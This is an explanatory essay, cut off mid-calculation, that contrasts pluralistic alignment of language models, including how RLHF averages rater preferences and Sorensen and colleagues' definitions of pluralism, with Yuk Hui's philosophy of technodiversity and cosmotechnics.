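# Diversity of values and diversity of technical systems in AI pluralism

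## What are the two ideas of diversity in AI?

AI pluralism is a loose name for the view that AI should not impose one set of values, or one way of doing things, on everyone who uses it. People who hold this view want different kinds of diversity. Researchers in pluralistic alignment want a single AI system to represent the values and perspectives of many people. The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui wants several technologies based on different ideas of what technology is for, which he calls technodiversity. Accepting one of these ideas does not commit someone to the other.

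Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. A developer who takes pluralistic alignment seriously will want the chatbot to explain how the choice looks to someone who puts family duty first and to someone who puts the father's safety first, or to answer from within the woman's own tradition if she asks for that. Someone who thinks along Hui's lines (the example is not his) would look at the chatbot itself, which treats a family's trouble as one individual's question and returns advice within seconds, whatever the advice is. People working in a different technical tradition might have made something other than a chatbot for the same trouble, perhaps something for the household or the street.

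### Language models and alignment

Most of the debate concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, it picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on a very large number of internal settings, called weights. Developers set these weights by training the model in stages rather than by hand.

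In pretraining, developers have a model predict each next piece of an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the pieces that really came next. The penalty for one prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, and the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If seven in ten sentences that begin "the wedding took place in the" continue with "church", the model does best by giving "church" a probability of 0.7. A pretrained model therefore picks up the habits of the people who wrote the text, roughly in proportion to how much they wrote. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this that developers might represent a population better simply by training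 on more of its writing.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add further training stages, called post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers, then collect preference ratings, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from these ratings to give every answer a score *s*. It fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

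Training on human feedback gives each answer one score, the same for every rater. If six raters in ten prefer a frank answer to a gentle one, the frank answer scores about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 6/4. A model pushed hard towards high scores will give the frank answer nearly every time, so the preference of the other four raters almost disappears from its behaviour. In practice developers also hold the model near its starting point, which softens the effect. Sorensen and colleagues object that such methods assume an "average" human preference and treat the variation between people as noise, when it is information. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that people often describe averaging as democratic. It also concedes that developers could, in principle, design the feedback step to preserve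 disagreement and represent minorities. On that view, the loss comes from present habits and incentives and is not inherent in the technique.

Developers call much of this work alignment, though the word has several meanings. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) treat alignment as a relation, ask what each use of the word seeks to align and to what, and find three ideals. Some researchers mean that a model reliably does the tasks its developers intend. Others mean that AI systems, in actual use, do not worsen social ills such as misinformation or inequality. A third group, with whom the phrase "AI alignment" began around 2016, means that a future and far more capable system would not pursue its own aims against human interests. Pluralistic alignment is closest to the second of these ideals. One failure that Jha and colleagues list under it is a language model whose apparent opinions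 differ from those of the wider population.

Their two questions also help to separate the two ideas of diversity, though they do not use them for that. Pluralistic alignment usually keeps a single general-purpose model and tries to align it with diverse values, while Hui calls for diverse technical systems.

### Value pluralism, relativism and plain disagreement

Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine goods and that they do not all reduce to a single master value. It is a claim about values and only indirectly about people. Suppose a government wants to flood a valley for a reservoir, and villagers have buried their dead there for centuries. A monist, who believes in one master value such as total welfare, will convert both the water and the graves into welfare and compare the totals. A value pluralist will say that drinking water and duty to the dead are both real goods,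 and that the government gives up something valuable whichever it chooses. A relativist will say that the graves are sacred by the villagers' standards but not by the engineers', and that no higher standard exists by which either side could be mistaken. A poll might find that 70 per cent of the country favours the dam, but that would not settle which of the three views is right, and some respondents may favour the dam only because they are wrong about the rainfall.

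The modern discussion owes much to the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who held that human goods can be real and legitimate and still incompatible, as Mushkani (2026) summarizes him in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*. Mushkani adds the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang, for whom values can be incommensurable or incomparable. Goods are incommensurable if they share no unit of measurement, and incomparable if nobody can rank them. A person may judge that the graves matter more than the water in this valley without having a unit to express by how much. Incommensurability, the weaker claim, is already a problem for AI because, as Mushkani points out, training usually needs labels, rankings or scores, and the score *s* in RLHF is such a common unit.

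Writers on pluralistic alignment do not always distinguish pluralism from relativism. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) says the field's core premise is that there is no one "correct" set of human values for AI systems to adopt, which a relativist could accept. But the same passage presents pluralistic alignment as an alternative to spreading bias and systematic injustice, and a strict relativist has no basis for calling another culture's arrangements unjust. The paper also appeals to Berlin, whose pluralism fits its purpose better. In his view, several values are genuine and no single ordering of them is correct, but some things people have valued are still wrong.

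A subtler mistake is to treat disagreement of opinion as disagreement of values, because opinion is the part that researchers can measure. Sorensen and colleagues cite Berlin and other theorists of pluralism among their reasons for wanting plural systems. But they count an answer as "reasonable", and so one that a plural model ought to include, if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or if significant swaths of the population agree with it. They also allow developers to impose further limits, for instance for safety. Under the popularity test, a widespread factual error could count as reasonable, while a genuine value with few adherents might not. Surveys are still useful, since they are what researchers have and a good pluralist would want to know what people think. But a model can match a population's opinions very well without anybody having shown that it represents the population's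 values.

Hui could also be accused of relativism, since he writes that moralities, cosmologies and the ways of uniting them vary between cultures. But he does not conclude that all values are equally acceptable. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), he wants to overcome modernity "without falling back into war and fascism", and he distances himself from traditionalists who would turn a culture's past into a fixed essence. He expects these judgements to hold across cultures.

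### Who holds the two ideas

Hui is Professor of Philosophy and holds the Chair of Human Conditions at Erasmus University Rotterdam. According to the university, he studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong before turning to philosophy. He then wrote his doctoral thesis at Goldsmiths in London under Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a French philosopher of technology, and took his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at Leuphana University Lüneburg. His book *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) is the main source of the term cosmotechnics, by which he means the unification of cosmic and moral order through technical activity. He already argued for many cosmotechnics in the 2017 essay, but without the word technodiversity, which appears in the subtitle of a 2020 Spanish collection of his essays. His latest book, *Kant Machine*, came out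 in 2026.

Pluralistic alignment has no single founder, and most of its adherents work in computer science. Sorensen and colleagues, whose roadmap gave the field its usual vocabulary, come from the University of Washington, Stanford, MIT and the Allen Institute for AI. They presented the roadmap in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in computer science. By 2026 the same conference had a workshop on pluralistic alignment, for which Mushkani, of the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute, wrote his paper. According to the roadmap, one model can be plural by giving the whole range of reasonable answers, taking on a perspective on request, or reproducing the spread of answers in a population.

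The two camps also respond to different problems. Sorensen and colleagues are concerned that companies now sell one general system to people with very different values, while developers tune it towards a single averaged preference. They add that people deliberate better when they meet diverse ideas, and that many modern societies value pluralism in itself. Hui is concerned with globalisation and the ecological crisis. He thinks that a regional European understanding of technology has become the only one available, and he wants to "refuse this homogeneous technological future". In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, an interview with Nathan Gardels, he describes cosmotechnics as the way "technology is infused with a worldview", and says that China's modernisers of the past 150 years adopted the Western meaning of technology. A chatbot that gave every user a perfectly balanced answer would meet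 most of what Sorensen and colleagues ask for, but it would not address Hui's complaint.

### Two questions, and who has asked them

The two ideas appear compatible, since each of several technical lineages could include systems that represent many outlooks. But a single system that represents many outlooks has to describe them all in its own terms, and if it accommodates them well enough, there might be no reason to build any other. Whether these worries are justified is partly an empirical question.

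The two ideas also differ in where they locate values. A language model's values might lie in its answers, in the text and ratings used to train it, in the categories its developers sort the world into, in its design and purpose, or in the practices of the people around it. Researchers in pluralistic alignment look first at the answers and the training that produces them. But *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that a model with diverse outputs can still reach its users as a single voice if nobody designs the interface for plurality. Hui would look at the model's design and purpose, and at the understanding of the world behind them.

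A project that uses many AI systems may be pursuing either diversity of values or diversity of technical systems. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes an approach called modular pluralism, in which a large language model collaborates with a pool of smaller ones, each trained further on the writing of a politically or culturally distinct community. All of these are language models doing the same job, and the aim is pluralistic alignment. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) treats diversity of values as a property of a whole group of AI agents, in this case agents for five cultures. Across 18 such groups, each running on a single underlying model, the correlation between a group's diversity and its alignment was weak (*r* = −0.12). With only 18 data points, the true relation could still be moderate in either direction, so this is weak evidence that diversity and alignment measure different things.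 In any case, a group can score high on diversity of values even when all its agents work in the same way.

Almost no one seems to have compared the two ideas directly, at least in English, though some writers come close. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones and neglects other cosmologies, a concern close to Hui's. *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (2026) explicitly discusses cosmotechnics, but for the study of human–computer interaction. Gardels, who interviewed Hui, argues in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that human values are too diverse to fit one universal model.

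The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two ideas is Bashir's *some notes on value alignment*, a set of undated personal notes that contrasts Hui with the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Bashir does not present Gabriel's work on AI and value as pluralistic alignment. Gabriel argues that people who cannot agree on values may still accept a fair procedure for choosing principles for AI. Bashir doubts that this is enough. An American conservative, a European social democrat and an Islamic scholar may disagree on whether an AI system should filter hate speech, and the two who favour a filter may disagree on what it should catch. With no neutral ground between them, much depends on who controls the procedure.

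Bashir then turns to Hui, and argues that by the time anyone asks whose values a system should reflect, people have already made the basic choices about what kind of thing to build, and alignment starts from those choices. His example is *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an old Chinese conception of political order in which rulers drew their legitimacy from harmony with the cosmos rather than from fair procedure. He suggests that in a society that understood its technology this way, the question "whose values?" might not arise as a separate problem.

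The *tianxia* example is weaker than the argument around it. The question disappears only where everybody recognises Heaven as an authority, and Bashir grants that such a cosmotechnics is impossible where people do not conceive of Heaven this way. Two societies with different cosmotechnics would still share a planet and probably a network, and would need some way to handle disagreements. The point about what comes first does not depend on *tianxia*, and Bashir notes that Gabriel accepts much of it.

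Direct comparison of the two ideas has gone little further than these notes, so the comparison below is reconstructed from both literatures and should not be attributed to Hui or the alignment researchers. Much of it depends on whether early choices about what to build carry a view of the world, which Hui tries to show from the history of technical thought in China.

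## What does Yuk Hui mean by technodiversity, and what would it ask of AI?

Technodiversity is Hui's answer to the question of whether technology is one thing or several. He frames this question as an antinomy, Immanuel Kant's term for a pair of opposed claims that both seem to have good grounds. The thesis is that technology is an anthropological universal, with local variations, because every society makes tools that extend the body, as a hammer does, or store memory, as a written list does. The antithesis is that technology is not universal, because particular cosmologies enable and constrain each technology in ways that go beyond its usefulness. A society's idea of what the world is like and how people ought to behave in it may steer its members towards some techniques and away from others.

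A cosmology, in this sense, is an account of how the world fits together and where people stand in it, and it has moral content. Hui told his interviewers in *Placing Technology* (Perera and Koh, 2024) that it orients people in their dealings with animals, plants and the land. In *I don't think we can get a fairer world by collecting more*, an undated interview with the Basque magazine Argia that exists in English only as a machine translation, he gives the example of people who leave small fish in the water so that there will be fish next year. He adds that people may conclude from their cosmology that some things ought not to be developed at all. This second point is more useful than the fish example, because a ministry can set a minimum mesh size for nets for the same reason without relying on a cosmology.

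### One technology or several

Hui (2016), in *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, states the thesis more exactly, using a distinction that the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986) drew between technical tendencies and technical facts. A technical tendency is something toolmakers anywhere will arrive at because it is efficient, such as the wheel. Technical facts are the accidental details that result when a tendency meets local circumstances, such as whether the wheel has spokes. If this account is complete, materials, climate and chance are enough to explain why technologies differ, without considering their makers' beliefs about heaven.

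Hui doubts that circumstances explain enough. He asks whether Leroi-Gourhan's model can account for the variety of the world's technologies, or for the different pace of invention in different places, and he proposes cosmology as the missing factor. His best example is Chinese medicine, which describes the body in the same terms that Chinese thinkers used for the cosmos, such as yin and yang and the five phases (*wu xing*). The cosmology supplies the concepts physicians work with, and they could not state a diagnosis without it. His historical evidence is weaker. He told Argia that China and India were ahead of Europe in science and technology before the sixteenth century, that modern science then developed only in Europe, and that other ways of thinking about technology had probably existed until then. They probably had, but coal, trade or the organisation of states might explain the divergence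 just as well.

The two sides of the antinomy conflict less than their wording suggests. The ability to extend the body and store memory outside the head can be universal, while what people make with it, and what they think they are doing, differ from place to place. Hui accepts this. When Romero Contreras (2025), in *Técnica, individuación y mediación*, pressed him on what "technology itself" might be, he answered that he did not think anyone could stretch its universality further than Leroi-Gourhan had. The disagreement is therefore about whether cosmology explains anything that local circumstances do not. Pavanini, in *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective*, sees the same potential tension between technics as a universal human category and technics as something each culture develops and understands differently, and calls reconciling the two one of Hui's foremost concerns.

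This also makes sense of Hui's startling claim that technics, as certain European philosophers define it, never existed in China. He means that China lacked the European philosophical concept, not that it lacked tools. In his vocabulary, *technics* covers every kind of making and practice, *technē* is the Greek understanding of it, and *technology* is the radical turn that making took in modern Europe, towards ever more automation. He looks for the reason China lacked the concept in the myths behind it. In the Greek story, the Titan Prometheus steals fire from the gods, gives it to human beings and suffers for it, so technical skill begins in theft and conflict with the gods. The Chinese stories have no such rebel. They tell of three leaders of ancient tribes, whom people took for gods only after their deaths. Nüwa made human beings from clay and patched the broken sky with coloured stones,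 Fuxi invented the eight trigrams, and Shennong, the "divine farmer", risked poisoning himself by tasting hundreds of plants to learn which were safe to eat. In these stories, sages give people technical skill out of kindness. Such myths are good evidence of how people thought and talked about making things, but much weaker evidence that their tools were different.

### From Heidegger's two kinds of technics to many

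Hui preliminarily defines cosmotechnics as the uniting of cosmic and moral order through technical activity, which includes both craft and art. A person who makes or does something skilfully acts on her understanding of the world and also acts well or badly by her own standards, so the skilled act brings the two orders together.

Hui develops the idea in response to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who distinguished two notions of technics. For Heidegger, the Greek *technē* was a bringing forth, in which the maker helps something new to appear. He called the essence of modern technology *Gestell*, usually translated as enframing, in which everything appears as a stock to measure, calculate and exploit. A river, for example, appears as a source of electric power. Heidegger allowed for no third kind. In the 1940s he noted privately that if communism came to power in China, the country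 would presumably become "free" for technology. Hui takes this to mean that the Chinese would be unable to resist technology under communist rule. He attributes the lack of resistance to people in the East not having thought hard enough about technology in their own terms.

Hui starts from Heidegger's distinction between Greek *technē* and modern technology to argue that there are more than two kinds of technics. If the two have different essences, as Hui put it to Romero Contreras, then they do not belong to one lineage, and Europe by itself already had more than one technics. He sees no reason to force everything that people made in China, Japan or Mexico into one of those two categories. The argument is neat, but it shows less than he needs. The Greek and modern kinds came one after the other, and by Heidegger's account enframing left no room for anything else. Technodiversity requires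 several kinds to exist at the same time and in the same economy.

Modern technology has a cosmotechnics too, and is not a neutral, merely practical exception. Hui identifies this cosmotechnics with what the anthropologist Philippe Descola calls naturalism, the division of the world into nature and culture, which became dominant in the West in the seventeenth century. Descola counts three other basic ontologies, or ways of sorting what exists: animism, totemism and analogism. He distinguishes the four by whether people take other beings to resemble them inwardly, in spirit, and outwardly, in body. A naturalist thinks that a reindeer has the same kind of body as a human being but no comparable inner life, and an animist thinks the reverse.

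Hui learned from Descola and other anthropologists of the "ontological turn", who take such differences between peoples seriously, but he complains that they concentrate on nature and neglect tools. In his book on China he makes what he calls a very bold claim, that there is no cosmology as such, only cosmotechnics. He told Perera and Koh that a cosmology cut off from technical practice becomes merely a marker of identity, like the statement on an archaeological museum's wall that the Chinese descend from the yellow clay of Nüwa and not from Adam and Eve. He told Argia that when people's beliefs about the world have no connection to the technology they use every day, the beliefs eventually end up in the museum.

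### The butcher's knife

Hui bases the Chinese case on two old words, *Qi* and *Dao*. *Qi* means a utensil, and is written with a different character from the *qi* that means breath or energy. *Dao* literally means a way or path, but Hui says it is neither a thing nor a concept. An ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes* places Dao "above forms" and Qi "below forms". Ritual vessels are also Qi, and in classical Confucianism people who use them in a rite seek unity between the heavens and human beings. Uniting Qi with Dao is therefore as much a moral achievement as a technical one. Hui draws on the twentieth-century philosopher Mou Zongsan, who held that Kant had at most examined morality metaphysically, whereas Chinese metaphysics starts from morality.

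Hui's worked example is the butcher Pao Ding, from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. When Duke Wen Huei asks him about the Dao of cutting up cattle, Pao Ding replies that he loves the Dao, which is more splendid than skill. At first he saw only a whole bullock, and after three years he saw its parts. Now he works by intuition instead of sight. He follows the animal's natural structure, sliding the blade into the gaps without touching a tendon, let alone a large bone, and he slows down at difficult spots to feel for the way through. Good butchers replace their knives every year because they cut through tendons, and bad ones every month because they hack at bones. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it still looks freshly sharpened. The duke says that he now knows how to live.

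In Hui's reading, the butcher perfects his craft by understanding the Dao of the animal, rather than by perfecting his tool or even his skill. The knife, which never meets anything hard enough to blunt it, becomes fully a knife. The example illustrates the definition convincingly, because one technical act brings together an order in the world (the way a bullock is put together) and an order of conduct (attentiveness, restraint, not forcing things).

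The story is less convincing as evidence for technodiversity, because Pao Ding's knife is ordinary and his superiority lies in how he works. Nor does the story contrast two cultures. The three butchers presumably share a language, a ruler and a cosmology, yet two of them ruin their knives. Hui half acknowledges the difficulty when he says that any concept of technics in the story is detached from the technical object. If cosmotechnics works this way, a different cosmotechnics might not need different machines. A translator who handled a language model as Pao Ding handles his knife would presumably use it for some sentences and not for others, and she could do this with the same model as everybody else.

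Hui warns that the butcher's story is only one example from antiquity and that the argument needs a much longer history. He says the relation between Qi and Dao went through several phases as thinkers responded to the decline of the Zhou dynasty, the spread of Buddhism and the arrival of modernity. After the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, they discussed it widely without resolving it, because they understood technology poorly and were too eager to find Western equivalents for Chinese terms. Hui wants to undo one such equivalence, the standard Chinese word for metaphysics. It means "the study of what is above forms" and makes a Greek inquiry and a Chinese one look like the same subject. Unlike the butcher's story, this example shows people losing a way of thinking through translation while they were importing the machines.

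### Why he links it to biodiversity

Hui treats technodiversity as part of what he calls a matrix with biodiversity and noodiversity, or diversity of thought (from the Greek *nous*, mind). He shares the term "noodiversity" with his teacher Stiegler, whose essay "Noodiversity, Technodiversity" came out in 2020.

Hui gave Argia the example of pesticides. People used to deal with pests differently from place to place, which took a great deal of local knowledge. In the twentieth century, pesticides came to look like the only solution, whatever they might do to the surroundings, and when the disaster came nobody knew what to do. The three losses reinforce one another. Pesticides kill species, people stop practising other methods, and with fewer methods in use they have fewer ideas to fall back on. That is why he says that talking about protecting birds is not enough without also talking about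 the technology people use on the land where the birds live.

Hui's remarks on timekeeping to Perera and Koh show how a device can displace a way of thinking even where no species is at risk. In the ancient world, people timed their harvests and hunts by the movements of the heavens, and the calendar had a moral meaning. Today satellite clocks supply the time for GPS, and time has lost that meaning. Hui doubts that this makes the older knowledge irrelevant, particularly in a society that prizes speed and keeps producing burn-out.

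Romero Contreras suggested to Hui that variety helps cultures survive, as genetic variation helps species, and that it does justice to the plurality of cultures. Both reasons for wanting variety have some merit. The first explains why variety can be valuable even to people who are content with the prevailing system, since that system may fail. But more technodiversity need not mean more biodiversity. Ten local ways of clearing a forest would add to the variety of techniques without helping the birds. Technodiversity helps biodiversity only if at least some of the techniques involve a better relation to the land, so their quality matters as well as their number. Hui would probably agree, since he wants plurality for a purpose. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) asks people to understand present technology in relation to "diverse human realities", so that it can help to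 maintain all three diversities.

### What he finds wrong with today's AI

Artificial intelligence first drew Hui to philosophy. As a computer engineering student, he noticed that the field raised many questions that nobody on the course was asking, such as what perception, intelligence and moral action are. When Argia asked him whether there is any diversity of artificial intelligences today, he said no.

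Hui acknowledges that the field has changed its idea of intelligence once. Early researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers represent the world in symbols and the machine draws logical inferences from them. A symbolic medical program might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck should be tested for meningitis. Hui calls this approach Cartesian and rationalist, because its builders assumed that the mind worked by inference from clear representations. Symbolic AI was later displaced by neural networks, in which nobody writes down the rules. Instead, training on data adjusts the connections in a large network, such as the weights of a language model, until it gives good results. Hui says that rationalism then gave way to empiricism, the view that the world consists of facts and that intelligence is the capacity to analyse them. He thinks this view is still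 narrow, because people also use intelligence every day in dealing with their communities.

If intelligence is understood as the analysis of facts, any failure looks like a shortage of facts. Hui's example is face recognition that fails on Black faces. The industry responds by adding more photographs of Black faces to the data, but Hui does not believe this makes the world fairer. He is right that accuracy and fairness are different things, since a system that recognised everybody equally well could still be used by a police force that stops Black people more often. Adding photographs is therefore inadequate, but it may well prevent some false matches, which can send the wrong person to jail.

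With Romero Contreras, Hui extended the argument to finance. Alan Greenspan, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, partly blamed the 2008 crash on the industry having fed its machines only about twenty years of data. Hui replied that people with a hundred years of data would end up complaining that they had only a hundred, and that even those were incomplete. He criticizes the pursuit of ever larger datasets again in *Kant Machine*, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*. This criticism applies best to pretraining and less well to reinforcement learning, which depends more on scores than on a growing amount of text.

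Hui does not think the machines are stupid. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for answering notes in Chinese so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker, though he understood no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program need not understand either. Hui objects that this describes an eighteenth-century machine, in which causes and effects follow in a single chain, as in a watch that stops when one gear breaks. Today's machines work recursively, feeding results back into their own operation, and can use noise and failure to improve. He finds in them a "preliminary and basic form of reflection", purely formal and so poor at dealing with content, and he thinks people have put too much effort into drawing lines between humans and machines. The recursion still depends on people to tell the machine which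 of its decisions were right. Much of this work is cheap labour in developing countries, and he notes that critics of capitalism who complain of too little automation often overlook it.

Hui does object to the purpose the industry gives AI. In his account, the industry tells one story, in which machines imitate people and then replace them, and repeats it until it seems inevitable. He would rather treat AI as a prosthesis, an artificial organ that extends what its user can do. He told Romero Contreras that he will have ChatGPT edit a paragraph of English or Spanish but cannot ask it to write an essay for him, because he also writes from intuition, mood and political concern. He also thinks artificial organs can disturb body and soul, as when apps wear down people's attention or get them addicted, and he blames social media and video games in particular.

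When Romero Contreras asked what global regulation AI needed, Hui said that he was neither a politician nor an ethicist and that regulation was not his concern. He cared more about alternative models of AI, meaning new designs for how people's data is used, for recommendation systems and for how people and machines interact. He also wanted a new industrial agenda. Companies now compete over quantity of data, efficiency and speed of computation in order to replace human beings. He wanted them to improve human beings instead, by giving people the time and skills to reach their own goals. This requires a new political economy of automation, which he is working on at his university, and a rereading of Adam Smith and Karl Marx.

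Researchers in pluralistic alignment begin with what a chatbot says about contested moral questions, which none of these proposals addresses. The proposals are also surprisingly modest. A recommendation system that did not exploit its users' attention would be welcome, but an engineer in California who had never heard of Qi and Dao could design one. Little in Hui's list depends on his cosmological argument, though his example of the Amazon comes closer to it. A Brazilian group approached him in 2023 because Elon Musk's satellite service, Starlink, had brought the internet to the rainforest, and Indigenous people there could now use mobile phones and shop online. Speaking to Perera and Koh, he asked whether these communities had to go through the same modernisation as everybody else, or whether other social networks and other kinds of community organisation were possible. This is a better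 question than the one about recommendation systems because it starts with a place and its people, but by his account it was still unanswered.

### Does technodiversity freeze cultures?

Writing about "Chinese cosmotechnics" risks suggesting that China has one timeless way of thinking, and that Chinese people ought to stick to it. In *Technology After Hegemony*, the Los Angeles Review of Books reviewer recognised that Hui wanted to avoid both universalism and essentialism (the belief that a people has a fixed inner nature), but at times found it hard to overlook phrasing that seemed essentialist. The review quotes his claim that each culture has its own cosmology, "a product of its own geography and the imagination of its people".

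Hui has answered this sort of charge several times, and he refuses to follow traditionalists in "substantializing tradition". He told Perera and Koh that readers who glance at the cover of his book take him for a Chinese nationalist or a Sino-futurist, but that China was only his example of something that could be done elsewhere. In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, he criticises attempts to find national or regional "alternative modernities" because they neglect technology, and he wants to conceive a future for non-modern knowledge. He hopes for a difference of "worlding", in how people make and inhabit a world, rather than of identity. He has also attacked the essentialist cliché that the East is organic and the West mechanistic. He says that Chinese intellectuals adopted this opposition only in the early twentieth century, and that it belongs to a particular moment in European history.

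These replies clear him of nationalism, and the last is itself anti-essentialist history. But part of the problem remains, because Hui also says that every non-European culture must systematise its own cosmotechnics. That assumes somebody can tell where one culture ends and the next begins, and who may speak for it. His own material makes this assumption hard to defend. By his account, qi has different meanings in different Chinese doctrines, and the *Zhuangzi* is a Daoist book, so even the one case he has worked out in detail contains more than one cosmotechnics. He would lose little by giving up the assumption. Technical lineages could then belong to any group with a shared practice and a shared understanding of it, with or without an ancient civilisation behind them.

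Relativism is a political problem related to essentialism, and Hui is franker about its difficulty. If every people has its own moral and cosmic order, a government that abuses women can call this its culture and tell outsiders not to interfere. Hui raised this case himself with Perera and Koh. He thinks people have to challenge both universalism and this "reactionary and superficial relativism", and he calls the question unresolved. He expects some judgements to hold across cultures, but his work offers no standard for telling a good cosmotechnics from a bad one.

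### Craft and the market

Hui told Romero Contreras that he did not propose traditional techniques such as weaving or dyeing as alternatives to modern technology, and that doing so would be worse than being a Luddite. He explores other cosmotechnics to find other assumptions about knowledge, about what exists and about the cosmos, from which people could "reframe" modern technology. In the 2017 essay he also gave a historical reason for not returning to older techniques, which is that modern technology has changed non-European countries so thoroughly that there is hardly any way to restore what was there before.

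Reframing is the weakest term in Hui's vocabulary, because it is hard to know when anybody has done it. One of his few illustrations comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who admired the television antenna. The antenna is rigid but points into the distance, and it stands on a high place that suits both the transmission network and the natural shape of the land. Simondon saw this meeting of the two as a contemporary form of magic, and Hui takes it as a hint of how modern technology and natural geography might converge. But the antenna was an ordinary factory product, and only its siting and Simondon's way of looking at it were special. Like the butcher's knife, it shows people fitting an ordinary device into a meaningful order without changing the device.

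Romero Contreras asked whether, under present-day capitalism, diversity would not soon turn into competition and end as a set of options on the market. Hui replied that we are doomed if we begin by assuming that the market can absorb everything, including its opponents. He finds this attitude cynical, though it seems critical, and meets it more and more among the young left. He pointed to Saint-Simon and his followers, early socialists who had a different idea of industrialisation and their own programme for markets and transport networks. The trouble with capitalism, he said, is that it turns everything into an instrument of profit and exploitation. His example was Twitter, which grew out of a prototype that activists used to keep each other informed and is now Elon Musk's toy.

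The objection can be both disheartening and true, and Twitter is an odd example for Hui to choose because it is exactly what Romero Contreras feared. The example does show that technology can serve other purposes, since the activists built something for a purpose of their own and it worked, but they could not keep it. This suggests that a technical lineage needs owners, funds or laws that protect its purpose from the next buyer, and an account of cosmology will not supply them. Hui may have something like this in mind when he asks for a new political economy of automation, but he does not elaborate in the interview.

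### When do two AI systems belong to different lineages?

Hui wants several technical lineages and says that AI at present has no diversity, but his essays and interviews on AI give no test for what would count as a second lineage. He does offer a precedent and a set of questions. The precedent is Heidegger's distinction between two kinds of technics, which belong to different lineages because things appear to people as something brought forth in one and as stock in the other. The questions come from his talk with Argia, where he said that people in different places give different answers when asked what a thing, an animal, a tree or life is, and that a technology develops out of all these answers together. For AI, one would also have to ask what a user is, what intelligence is and what it means for a system to do well.

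A chatbot would not count as different just because a Chinese company built it, if it trains on much the same text and competes on the same measures as its American rivals. Hui told Perera and Koh that the push for "smartness" is much stronger in East Asia than elsewhere, with digital payment everywhere and roads rebuilt for self-driving cars. He traced this push to China's defeats by the West a century and a half ago and to an imagination rooted in European modernity.

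It is harder to say whether a different method makes a different lineage. Symbolic AI and neural networks rest on different ideas of what intelligence is, so by the questions above they should be different lineages, yet Hui presents both as part of a story with too little variety. He may think a different method is not enough without a different purpose, or he may mean only that neural networks displaced symbolic AI, so the two no longer exist side by side. The same question arises with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and feedback. Hui edited a book on cybernetic projects in the United States, the Soviet Union, Latin America, China, Poland and elsewhere, which shared the key concepts of feedback and information but served very different states. He speaks of "various nuanced understandings" and of failed attempts to appropriate the science outside the United States,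 but does not say whether any of these was a lineage of its own.

It matters whether new ways of thinking about technology must come before new machines. Digital Milieu's *Angelaki special issue (Vol 25, No.4)* (2020) lists the contents of the journal's issue on cosmotechnics, including an essay by the philosopher Pieter Lemmens that places Hui between Heidegger and Stiegler. Heidegger held that no device could change how the world appears to people, while Stiegler held that devices such as alphabetic writing made new ways of thinking possible. Someone who sides with Heidegger will expect nothing from alternative recommendation systems until people think differently about technology, whereas someone who sides with Stiegler will start building them in the hope that the thinking follows. Hui seems to combine the two views, describing cultural differences as causing differences in artefacts,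 which then reinforce the culture, "in a kind of feedback loop". That is plausible, but it means that a lineage could begin with either the culture or the artefacts, and that an unusual machine and an unusual way of using a common machine might both be early signs of one.

Hui's remark that people may learn from their cosmology what not to develop suggests a workable test. Two systems belong to different lineages if their makers start from different answers about what they are building and why, and if each group would therefore reject something the other counts as an improvement. Most chatbot developers count faster answers, longer conversations and more personal data as improvements. A community in the Amazon that wanted a network for settling its own affairs might regard all three as faults, and would then be working in a different lineage even if it used the same chips and mathematics.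 The test is not Hui's, and from his point of view it has the drawback of allowing for degrees, where he, following Heidegger, speaks of essences. It also does not cover Pao Ding, because his fellow butchers would have counted a knife that lasted nineteen years as an improvement too.

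## How can one AI system represent many values?

Most work on this question starts from three definitions in Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap. Suppose a survey in one country asks what should happen to a person's body after death, and 60 per cent of people choose burial, 30 per cent cremation and 10 per cent donation to a medical school. A chatbot asked the same question many times recommends burial 90 per cent of the time, cremation 8 per cent and donation 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but critics of post-training say it produces this kind of gap, making the most common answer more common and the others rarer.

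### Three definitions and one example

A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. The chatbot fails, and the total variation distance measures by how much. Take the difference between the two shares for each answer, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

½ × (|0.90 − 0.60| + |0.08 − 0.30| + |0.02 − 0.10|) = ½ × (0.30 + 0.22 + 0.08) = 0.30

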